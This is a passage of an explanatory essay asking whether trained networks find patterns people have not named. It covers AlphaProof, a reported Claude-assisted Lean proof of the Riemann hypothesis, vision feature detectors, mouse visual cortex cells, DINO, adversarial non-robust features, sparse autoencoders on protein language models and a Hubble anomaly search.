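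The transformer result makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same habits and may never explore certain positions. The rules allow ring positions, so the generator can produce them, but it almost never did. This resembles a prior that gives a real possibility very little weight. The gap is also the opposite of the one Schut and colleagues studied, since amateurs easily learn a pattern that a superhuman program lacks.

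### AlphaProof and exact feedback in mathematics

A proof checker gives mathematics something like the rules of a game. In Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, a mathematician writes a statement and then proves it in small steps. Lean's checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A training program can treat the statements left to prove as a board position, a proof step as a move, and a completed proof as a win.

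Mathematics has no opponent to keep providing new challenges, so a system also needs a supply of problems. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), gets them from people:

1. The developers first trained a network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Lean's library of human-written proofs.
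2. They used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean. Different translations of the same problems produced around 80 million formal statements.
3. The network and a tree search tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean checked the results.
4. The network trained on the successful attempts and then tried again.

A mistranslated problem can still be useful for training, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be correct. But Lean cannot detect that the statement differs from what the problem's author meant, so experts translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by hand.

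AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof spent days generating many variations of each one and training on them before returning to the original. It resembles the original AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero, because it began with human examples and then improved through its own checked attempts.

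### The Riemann hypothesis

Olympiad problems have known solutions, so solving them cannot show that a system can go beyond existing mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, has no known proof. It states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related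 functions. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms both results and a later, 76,000-line version of the proof.

Large language models such as Claude learn first from human-written text, yet one such model helped to produce a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years. Its training text therefore did not limit it to known mathematics. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because the theorem already followed from axioms that people had written down, though no one had found the proof.

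We cannot tell from the proof which kind of data made this possible. Claude learned existing definitions, theorems and methods from human text. Developers also train such models on feedback about their own answers, and in mathematics some of that feedback can come from automatic checks. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, though Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Lean could expose errors in the formal proof, and the amount of computation probably mattered. Researchers would have to remove one of these factors at a time, keeping the rest the same, to measure what each contributed. AlphaGo Zero is a clearer counterexample to the confinement claim for synthetic data alone, because it trained on no human games.

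## Features that vision networks find in natural images

AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences follow from the written rules of Go, but the claim that learned models can reveal unnamed patterns is about recordings of the world, which contain regularities that nobody wrote down. A photograph records how shadows fall, how fur differs from grass and how a lens blurs the background, and people have words for only some of this. Training reinforces anything that reduces a network's error, whether or not it has a name. A network trained to predict many things about images may therefore represent regularities that nobody specified.

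This argument shows only that such features are possible. A network needs to learn only the regularities that help with its training objective, and people may have named all of those. It can also learn a feature that its designers never asked for but that other people had already described. Labels don't determine whether a network's intermediate features are ones people have named, because they specify only its final answer, and the intermediate features develop during training.

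### High-low frequency detectors

InceptionV1 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with labels that name objects but don't describe textures or edges. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Schubert and colleagues examined the units in the network's early layers one by one. A unit is one of the quantities that a layer computes at each position in the image. In a layer about a third of the way through the network, they unexpectedly found 15 units that respond to fine detail on one side and a coarse or smooth pattern on the other.

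Some units in vision networks respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarser detail on the other. Researchers tested this in three ways. First, they started from random noise and adjusted it to make a unit as active as possible, which produced images with fine texture on one side only. Second, they collected the photographs that activated a unit most, such as one of a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurred background. Third, they made artificial patterns with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other, and rotated them. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

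The connections between layers show how the detectors work. Most of the earlier units that feed them respond either to fine textures or to coarse ones, largely regardless of angle. On one side, a detector has positive connections to the fine-texture units and negative connections to the coarse-texture units. On the other side, the signs are reversed.

These detectors help find the edges of objects because photographers usually focus on their subject and leave the background blurred. A change from fine detail to blur can mark an object's edge even where colour and brightness stay the same. Schubert and colleagues listed the 20 units in the next layer most strongly connected to the detectors, and eight of those units help detect boundaries. These boundary units mostly respond the same way whichever side has the finer detail. But the detectors also respond where there is no object boundary,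 for example between a music player's brushed metal and its shiny screen.

Schubert and colleagues found similar units in three other networks (AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet), at about the same relative depth. They also found likely examples in a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places. The detectors are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. They add that a network trained on an extreme synthetic dataset might not develop these detectors. For instance, a renderer that kept everything in focus would remove one of the main reasons to have them.

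The pattern was already partly familiar, since photographers had a word, bokeh, for the look of out-of-focus areas. The detectors are also easy to understand from a few examples. They are good evidence that a network can develop a feature its designers neither specified nor expected, but weak evidence that it can find one unknown to people.

### Similar cells in mouse visual cortex

Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported brain cells with a similar preference. They studied the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes:

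1. They showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs for half a second each and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons.
2. Overnight, they trained networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after adjustment for noise.
3. For each neuron they studied further, they used these networks to generate the image with the strongest predicted response. They then generated 20 more images that differed as much as possible from one another, each with a predicted response of at least 85% of that maximum.
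4. The next day, they showed the generated images to the same neurons.

In tests on 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the predicted 85%. For many neurons, the images varied mainly in one part of the area to which the neuron responds. Any piece of a particular texture worked there, while the other part needed a fixed pattern. Removing the texture from the best image reduced the neurons' response to 33%, and removing the fixed pattern reduced it to 74%.

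The researchers then compared the two parts in 1,200 randomly chosen neurons. In about 77% of them, the texture part favoured finer detail than the fixed part, and in about 5% it favoured coarser detail. They also ran more than a million pieces of bird photographs through the predictive networks. For 51% of neurons, the bird's outline matched the division between the two parts better in the most effective pieces than in random ones, and for 5% it matched worse.

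The evidence is stronger for the two-part structure than for its role in finding objects. Ding and colleagues confirmed the structure in live mice, but the results on fineness and bird outlines come from the predictive networks. The researchers describe the cells as closely parallel to high-low frequency detectors. However, the fixed part of a mouse cell needs a specific pattern, whereas those detectors accept coarse patterns in general.

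The mouse study also supports the claim that learned models can reveal patterns people have not named. Researchers trained its networks on recorded brain activity, with no human labels as targets. The networks led them to a kind of response that nobody had described in these cells, which they then confirmed by experiment. The visual cue itself was more familiar. Ding and colleagues cite earlier research in which people used differences in fineness to separate an object from its background, and often saw the finer region as the object.

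### How DINO learns without labels

DINO, a method that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trains a vision transformer on photographs alone. It uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher:

1. Take a photograph and cut out two large pieces and several small ones at random. Alter their colours and blur some of them.
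2. Give all the pieces to the student and only the large ones to the teacher.
3. Have each network output a list of probabilities. The entries have no assigned meanings.
4. Adjust the student so that its output for one piece moves closer to the teacher's output for a different piece of the same photograph.
5. Move the teacher's parameters slightly towards the student's, and repeat with new photographs.

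If P_t and P_s are the teacher's and student's probabilities, step 4 reduces

−Σ P_t log P_s

Step 5 replaces the teacher's parameters θ_t with

λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_s

where θ_s are the student's parameters. The value of λ starts at 0.996, so the teacher at first moves only 0.4% of the way towards the student at each step. This makes the teacher a running average of past students, and it performs better than the current student throughout training. The slow update is essential to the method. When Caron and colleagues simply copied the student at every step, accuracy on ImageNet was 0.1%, compared with 72.8% for the slow average.

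The two networks could also agree by giving the same output for every photograph, which would teach them nothing. To prevent this, DINO subtracts a running average from the teacher's output so that no single entry dominates, and sharpens the probabilities so that they do not all become equal. Unlike contrastive learning, DINO does not directly push the representations of different photographs apart.

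### Object outlines without outline labels

A vision transformer calculates how much attention to give each patch of an image when it summarises the whole. Caron and colleagues trained DINO on ImageNet without labels and found that these attention weights often traced the outlines of objects. To measure this, they kept the patches that received 60% of the attention and compared them with outlines people had drawn. They scored the match as the area the two shapes shared, as a percentage of the area they covered together.

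DINO scored 45.9, compared with 27.3 for a network of the same design trained with labels and 22.0 for a random baseline. DINO's training included no outlines and no reward for finding them. Caron and colleagues note that other self-supervised methods seem to share this property, and that self-supervised convolutional networks also contain information about outlines, though it is harder to extract.

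Object outlines are another example of something a network learned without its designers specifying it, but which people already knew. The same is true of the categories that such networks learn. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested whether the sign of a single number inside a network could be used to tell if a photograph belonged to a broad group such as fish or furniture. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at least one number scored above 0.70 for nine of 12 groups in DINOv2, the successor to DINO. In a network trained with labels, at least one did so for 11 of the 12.

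### Image alterations as assumptions

As in contrastive learning, the alterations in DINO's first step determine what the network learns to ignore, such as colour. Cropping also builds in the assumption that different parts of one photograph belong together.

*Two Global Crops Suffice* (Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski, 2026) tested which of these assumptions matter by retraining the same type of network on ImageNet with parts of the method removed. It then measured how often each network matched corresponding points in pictures of two different objects of the same kind, such as the same ear on two cats. DINOv2 adds a task in which the student predicts the teacher's features for hidden patches.

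| Training method | Points matched correctly |
|---|---|
| DINOv2: two large crops, eight small crops and hidden patches | 42.5% |
| DINO: two large crops and eight small crops | 32.0% |
| Two large crops only | 31.2% |
| One large crop, with two different sets of colour changes | 20.1% |
| One large crop and eight small crops | 10.6% |
| Crops from different photographs of the same category | 7.3% |
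| Hidden patches only | 6.8% |

Training DINO on two large crops from different positions in each photograph produced most of its ability to match parts. Adding small crops barely improved this ability, although it raised accuracy on ImageNet's categories from 72.4% to 79.1%. Hiding patches helped only when combined with the crops.

When training required agreement between two different photographs, paired using human categories, the network lost almost all of its ability to match parts. So the structure in DINO's features depended on a designer's assumption about pieces of the same photograph and on whatever regularities the photographs contained, not on hidden knowledge of categories.

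Sunagad and colleagues kept the colour changes in their experiments because networks trained on this amount of data need them. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that removing hand-made alterations has little effect on performance when the data, network and computing budget are large enough. It concludes that alterations help mainly by making the training data more varied, and only secondarily by training the network to ignore certain differences. The two findings are compatible, because a designer can drop the colour changes and still take crops from different positions.

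### DINOv3 and the choices that remain

DINO was trained on one million images and DINOv2 on 142 million, according to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*. DINOv3 used about 12 times as many as DINOv2. Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with networks that had learned from images paired with text, including SigLIP 2 and PEcore, keeping every network frozen. In the first of three tests, an existing algorithm located an object by grouping similar image patches, without any training on outlines. In the other two, the researchers fitted a simple classifier using human labels.

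| Network | Training data | Locating an object | Labelling each part of a scene | ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 66.1 | 55.9 | 88.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 55.6 | 49.5 | 87.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 20.5 | 42.7 | 89.1 |
| PEcore | Images and text | 14.2 | 38.9 | 89.3 |

DINOv3 was much better than the text-trained networks at finding where things are, and slightly worse at naming them. This may be partly because a caption can mention a dog without indicating where its outline is. However, DINOv3 identified species more accurately than the text-trained networks on the 2021 iNaturalist benchmark, scoring 89.8% against 87.0% for PEcore.

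People made many choices before and during this training. The Instagram photographs had already passed the platform's moderation, and a model called DINOv2 grouped them so that they could be sampled evenly. If DINOv2 could not distinguish a rare kind of image from a common one, the rare kind would not get its own group, and the sampling might leave it out.

Training on images from the field of interest does not always produce the most useful features for that field. Siméoni and colleagues also trained a version of DINOv3 on satellite images. *DINO Soars* (2026) notes that on GEO-Bench, a collection of tests that use images of the Earth's surface, this version performed worse than the one trained on ordinary photographs.

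Another choice concerned which features to protect. As training continued, DINOv3's accuracy on ImageNet's categories kept rising, but its ability to label the parts of a scene began to fall after about 200,000 steps. Patches that had nothing to do with each other were getting similar representations. The developers fixed this with a method called Gram anchoring, which compares the current network with an earlier version of itself. If each row of X describes one patch in the current network, and each row of G describes the same patch in the earlier one, the method reduces

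‖XXᵀ − GGᵀ‖²

Each entry in XXᵀ measures how similar two patches are. The features can change, but these similarities have to stay close to their earlier values. In one comparison, the best version of this method raised the score for labelling scenes from 50.3 to 55.7 and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged.

The developers noticed the decline because they had a benchmark with human labels for every part of a scene. If training had also damaged a feature that nobody had named, no benchmark would have shown it. Human categories can therefore affect which features a network keeps, even when it never trains on labels.

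### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Some patterns that networks use appear to be invisible to people, unlike a blurred background or an object's outline, which people can recognise once someone points it out. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes, often too slight to notice, that make a network give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these changes affect real, predictive patterns that people don't see, whereas researchers had often treated the errors as flaws in the networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained their networks on labelled images.

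They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true when an opponent makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but changes too small to see can make it misleading. Suppose the average of y · f(x), the label times the feature's value, is 0.3, and such changes can lower it by 0.5. The average then becomes −0.2, and the feature tends to indicate the wrong class.

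To test whether such features are enough to recognise real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on photographs with correct labels.
2. For each photograph, they picked a target class, usually a wrong one. A picture of a dog might get the target "cat".
3. They changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier answered "cat". People still saw a dog.
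4. They labelled the changed picture "cat".
5. They trained a new network only on these pictures and labels, then tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

One version used random target labels, while the other used a fixed rule under which, for example, every dog was labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content of the second version would classify real dogs as cats.

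| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned something from the slight changes that also predicts the correct class of ordinary photographs. This resembles subliminal learning, but that effect usually requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, got useful accuracy from networks of several different designs. Designs that learned more from the altered pictures were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network, which suggests that different networks learn some of the same invisible patterns.

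### Real properties or accidents of a dataset

Other researchers raised objections, some of which Ilyas and colleagues discuss in their paper. Gabriel Goh found that the slight changes also add faint traces of robust features, which can account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. This matters much less for the fixed rule, because the robust features there point strongly to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features do not have to explain all of them.

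*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of trained parameters. An adversarial example alone therefore does not show that a network has found a predictive pattern.

The relabelling experiment shows that the predictive patterns occur in unaltered test photographs, so they are not just errors in one network. But those photographs came from the same collections as the training images, so the patterns may belong to the dataset rather than to the objects. A faint pattern in a dog's fur or a trace of how someone resized the dog pictures could produce the same result. Networks can use traces of processing, as Saleknia and Sabokrou found with image size. The accuracy figures therefore show that people miss some predictive patterns in these datasets, but not that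 the patterns would help to recognise dogs in pictures taken and processed differently.

People might still be able to learn to see these patterns. The definition depends on which changes the researchers allow, and they choose changes that look small to people. Displaying the image differently might make some of the patterns visible. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" for a related reason, since the training objective does not favor the features people use.

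Designers can influence which features a network uses. Ilyas and colleagues built a set of images that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist adversarial changes. Ordinary training on those images produced a network that was also fairly resistant. They describe training for resistance as imposing a prior on which features a network may use, and argue that networks people can understand will need human priors of this kind. Such a prior can reduce accuracy because it removes patterns that help predict the right answer as well as accidents of the dataset.

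## Patterns found in unlabelled biological and astronomical data

Unnamed patterns seem more likely to turn up in protein sequences than in photographs, which people interpret so well that much of what a network finds in them is already familiar. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them, and its function depends on the shape it folds into. Biologists write each of the 20 standard amino acids as a letter, so a fragment of insulin is written MALWMRLLPLLA. Even an expert learns little from looking at such a string. Public databases hold billions of these sequences, and nobody has studied most of the proteins in a laboratory.

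### How a protein language model learns

A protein language model trains on sequences much as other language models train on text. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, describe the method for ESM-2, a widely used family of models. The trainer hides about 15% of the amino acids in a sequence, and the network gives a probability to each possible amino acid at every hidden position. Training reduces

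L = −Σ log p(aᵢ | visible amino acids)

where aᵢ is the true amino acid at hidden position i. If the network gives all 20 amino acids the same probability, the penalty is 3.0 per hidden position. If it gives the right one a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.7.

The training data contain no labels for shape or function, but both affect which amino acids occur where. In collagen, for example, every third amino acid is glycine, so a network that detects the repeat can fill in a hidden glycine. Evolution also leaves less obvious patterns, such as when two positions far apart in the sequence touch in the folded protein and a change at one often goes with a compensating change at the other. A network can use such pairs to make better predictions, and so learn something about the protein's shape. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that these models mainly store such evolutionary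 patterns and do not learn the underlying physics.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

ESM-2 represents each amino acid as a list of numbers that depend on both the amino acid and the rest of the sequence. In the smallest version, the list has 320 entries, called neurons. A single neuron often responds to one property, such as being part of a binding site, and to other, unrelated ones. Researchers call this superposition.

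A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list, x, as a longer list of features, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero for any one amino acid. Simon and Zou used 10,240 features for the 320 neurons. The autoencoder then rebuilds the original list from the features:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here b is a constant list, dᵢ is a fixed list of 320 numbers that belongs to feature i, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature. Training reduces

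‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the autoencoder could rebuild x from thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

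Researchers do not specify which properties the autoencoder should find. After training, they examine the proteins in which a feature is most active and look for what those proteins have in common.

### Known biology inside ESM-2

Simon and Zou compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a protein database that experts annotate by hand. They used 433 concepts from it, including binding sites, structural patterns and whole domains, which are sections of a protein that fold or function as a unit. To score a match, they combined precision P (the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the annotated region) with recall R (the share of annotated regions in which the feature is active at least once):

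F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Counting recall by region instead of by amino acid makes a large difference to a feature's score. One feature responds to two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but its recall would be 0.011 if every amino acid counted, giving an F1 of about 0.02. With recall counted by domain, its F1 is 1. Counting by domain is reasonable for a feature that marks one conserved spot, but it means that a "match" may cover only a small part of the annotated region.

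The researchers counted a feature as matching a concept if F1 exceeded 0.5 both on the 25,000 proteins they used to pair features with concepts and on another 25,000. As a control, they shuffled ESM-2's parameters, which destroys what it has learned, and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model.

| What the researchers examined | Most matches in any layer | Distinct concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
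| Single neurons | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
| Autoencoder features, shuffled model | 0 | 0 |

An autoencoder with 32 features per neuron has many more chances to match a biological concept by luck. Luck cannot explain the result, however, because the shuffled model had the same number of features and matched no biological concepts. Hundreds of the shuffled model's features did each respond to a single type of amino acid, so an autoencoder can produce tidy features that reflect its input data and nothing that the language model learned.

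These matches show that a network trained only to fill in hidden letters learned distinctions that biologists took decades to describe. They are rediscoveries, like the chess ideas that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero. Any new patterns would have to be among the features that match no Swiss-Prot concept, which make up more than four-fifths of the features across the six layers.

Simon and Zou grouped features with similar dᵢ lists and examined some groups that had no Swiss-Prot match. The three features in one such group all respond to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. One of these features is active at conserved positions around the site where bacterial versions of the enzymes bind the sugar. Most of the proteins that activate it strongly have a written description of the enzyme's activity in Swiss-Prot but no marked binding site. Simon and Zou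 used the marked site in one protein to propose sites in the others, and they note that these proposals still need validation.

### Larger models and automatic descriptions

Larger protein language models contain more recognisable biological concepts. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) looked for 476 Swiss-Prot concepts in two versions of ESM-2. They found 233 in the version with 3 billion parameters, but only 72 or 95 in the smallest version, depending on the type of autoencoder. In the larger model, features matched about three-quarters of the domains but only five or six of the 37 short sequence motifs.

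Simon and Zou had found 143 concepts in the same small model, using a different autoencoder and a slightly different list. The count therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and a concept that isn't counted may still be present in the network.

Because databases label so few features, Simon and Zou also asked a general language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe them. They gave it information about proteins that activated a feature to different degrees. The model wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict how strongly other proteins would activate that feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. Some good descriptions were of features with no Swiss-Prot label, including one for a spiral structure found in proteins with quite different functions.

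In 2026, developers applied this approach to every feature of a much larger autoencoder, built for the language model ESM Cambrian. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, released ESM Cambrian along with other new models (Rosetta Commons, *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*, 2026). According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the autoencoder has 16,384 features, exactly 64 of which are active for each amino acid, and a system built on GPT-5 described every feature. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 features), ligand-binding sites (2,984) and domains (2,254).

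Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* presents the 16,384 features as organising protein biology at every level of complexity. The developers chose that number before training, so it is not a count of biological properties. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* is more cautious, stating that training encourages each feature to capture approximately one concept and that a feature "may represent" a specific property.

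Having a language model describe every feature also doesn't show which patterns are new. The model learned its biology from existing literature, so it will tend to describe an unfamiliar feature in familiar terms, and a fluent description could hide the features that most deserve attention.

Hu and colleagues tested the features by using them to classify microbial enzymes. They fitted a simple classifier on about 3,900 enzymes and tested it on 974 others, with 161 possible classes. It was right 78.9% of the time using only a list of each protein's 64 most active features, and 85.6% when it also used their strengths. BLASTp, the standard tool for finding similar known sequences, scored 80.5%. For the 123 test enzymes where BLASTp found no similar sequence, the classifier using only the feature list had the right class among its top five predictions 62.1% of the time.

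In a harder test, Hu and colleagues left one class of enzymes at a time out of the classifier's training, then used the features to predict the broader type of reaction those enzymes catalyse. The predictions were right in 47.7% of cases, compared with 26.6% for a method based on three-letter fragments of the sequence and 14.3% for guessing. The features therefore carry information that extends to enzyme classes the classifier was not trained on, although ESM Cambrian had probably trained on those sequences without labels. Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 little-studied groups of proteins that may be enzymes. They identified these candidates from keywords in an existing database of protein families, not from the new features, and the candidates have not yet been tested in the laboratory.

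### Why an unannotated feature is not yet a discovery

A missing annotation may be an oversight. Simon and Zou found a feature that is active at one position in the Nudix box, a known motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, lists the motif for the remaining protein. Identifying the missing Swiss-Prot label is useful to the database's curators but is not new biology.

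A feature can also follow a familiar property that the database does not record. Setlur and colleagues tested whether the local shape of a protein's backbone could predict where each feature is active. They described the shape around each amino acid with measures such as curvature and twist, and added broad information about the amino acids nearby. In the fourth layer of the small ESM-2, these measures were statistically significantly related to 92.8% of features, compared with 61.5% for InterPro labels of individual positions. Many features without a database label are therefore related in some way to ordinary geometry. But significance only means that the relation is better than chance, and it may be weak for some features.

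Other features may be accidents of training. Parsan and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders can learn different features from the same data. A feature that appears in only one training run is a weak candidate for a pattern in nature, even if it looks meaningful in the few proteins someone chooses to inspect.

These alternatives suggest a series of checks:

1. Train another autoencoder from a different starting point and see whether the feature returns.
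2. Search several databases, the older literature and known protein structures for the same pattern.
3. Test whether the feature predicts something in species or protein families that played no part in finding it.
4. Change the feature inside the model and see whether the model's output changes as expected.
5. Test the prediction outside the model. For an enzyme, this could mean altering the amino acids in question and measuring its activity. For a galaxy, it could mean new telescope observations, and for a biomarker, new patients.

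Researchers have run several of these checks on familiar patterns. Setlur and colleagues applied their shape-based descriptions to proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples, and some still held. When they removed features linked to a particular shape, ESM-2's predictions of which amino acids touch changed accordingly.

Simon and Zou tested three features that respond to collagen's repeating glycines. They gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden position three places later, and strengthened the features only at the visible glycine. The model then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Strengthening features that respond to glycine in general had no such effect at a distance. This is good evidence that the model uses the three features to continue the repeat. But the intervention shows how the model works, and a model can use a pattern that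 has no role in a living cell.

Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) connect a model's internal activity to a laboratory result in *RumiFold*. They trained a general language model to predict protein shapes from ESM Cambrian's representations and then to answer questions about protein function. One test protein was human TMEM68, whose function was unknown until experiments in 2023 showed that it makes a type of fat. It stops doing so when a mutation changes the amino acid at position 130.

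Lu and colleagues excluded TMEM68 and similar proteins from the training data on functions and active sites, although a later training stage included the cow version with only general labels. When the model predicted the protein's function, position 130 received 11% of its attention, about five times as much as any of the other 323 positions. Erasing the model's stored information about that position lowered its predicted probability of catalytic activity from 0.85 to 0.65. Doing the same for any one of 24 comparable positions made almost no difference.

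The model picked out the position that experiments had already identified. Lu and colleagues write that the case "is not a discovery", since a biologist who compared TMEM68 with related enzymes would also have suspected position 130. They also chose this example from many. Across 369 other enzymes, the model's attention distinguished known active sites from other positions only about as well as a simple measure of how deeply each position is buried.

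None of these protein studies confirmed a feature that matched nothing known through laboratory experiments. The glycosyltransferase binding sites would be a natural place to try, though success would add detail to a known enzyme family. Ding and colleagues went further by confirming a newly found pattern in live mice.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Some researchers doubt that sparse autoencoders are useful at all. Two large evaluations in 2025 compared them with simpler methods for language models. Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on 113 tasks that involved detecting known concepts in text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than those using the model's original activity. Wu and colleagues found that asking a model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the matching feature. After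 such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that both evaluations tested the wrong use of autoencoders, because the researcher started with a concept and then acted on it. By the data processing inequality, features computed from a model's activity cannot add information to it, so a classifier trained directly on the activity has an advantage. But that classifier needs labelled examples, which people can supply only for concepts they already have. An autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts without being given a concept first. Peng and colleagues give the example of a project that used such a list to find which properties of news headlines predict clicks.

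This defence is reasonable, but it uses "unknown" in a weak sense. Peng and colleagues count a concept as unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Their own example is "surprise" as a predictor of clicks on headlines. Their evidence therefore supports using autoencoders to search a model, but doesn't show that the search finds patterns nobody has described. The loss of information also limits discovery, because if the autoencoder fails to reconstruct a rare pattern, no feature will correspond to it.

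### A search through 100 million Hubble images

Astronomers can look for the unfamiliar more directly by having a network rank images by how unusual they are. In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts* (2025), O'Ryan and Gómez used a network called AnomalyMatch to search small images of individual objects from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. Searching the whole collection took two and a half days. The European Space Agency announced the results in January 2026, in ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026).

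The search depended on human labels. O'Ryan and Gómez wanted to find discs of dust and gas around young stars, seen edge-on, and began with three examples plus a set of images they had labelled as ordinary. Training then combined labelled and unlabelled images:

1. The network learned to separate the labelled anomalies from the ordinary images.
2. It classified slightly altered copies of unlabelled images. Where it was confident, its answer became a provisional label for a more heavily altered copy of the same image.
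3. The researchers looked at the images with the highest anomaly scores, labelled more of them and trained the network again.

When the network gave high scores to colliding galaxies and other interesting objects, the researchers added them to the labelled anomalies. By the end, they had labelled 1,400 images, 375 as anomalies and 1,025 as ordinary. These labels covered a tiny share of the 99.6 million images, but they determined what the network was trained to find. For instance, the researchers labelled crowded star fields as ordinary. They note that many of the false alarms were unusual compared with the rest of the archive but of little interest to astronomers.

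They then inspected the 5,000 highest-scoring images, which came down to 1,339 after they removed repeated views of the same object. One of them sorted these into classes by eye and with the help of earlier publications. The main groups were:

| Class | Objects found | No earlier publication |
|---|---|---|
| Merging or interacting galaxies | 629 | 417 |
| Oddly shaped galaxies | 164 | 104 |
| Ordinary objects | 163 | 103 |
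| Gravitational lenses, in which a galaxy's gravity bends light from behind it | 140 | 86 |
| Jellyfish galaxies, which trail long streams of gas | 35 | 18 |
| Quasars multiplied by a gravitational lens | 5 | 0 |
| Edge-on discs around young stars | 2 | 0 |
| Unclassifiable objects | 43 | 43 |

ESA/Hubble states that more than 1,300 of the objects were true anomalies, but the paper counts 1,176 because it excludes the 163 ordinary ones. The paper also counts 810 objects that are absent from the literature, but its breakdown by class implies that about 100 of these are ordinary.

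Hundreds of these objects are new to astronomy, but nearly all belong to known kinds. The lens candidates still need confirmation from follow-up observations or modelling. The quasars are better evidence that the network could pick out kinds of object it had no labels for. It gave them high scores before the researchers had labelled any quasars, although astronomers already knew about all five.

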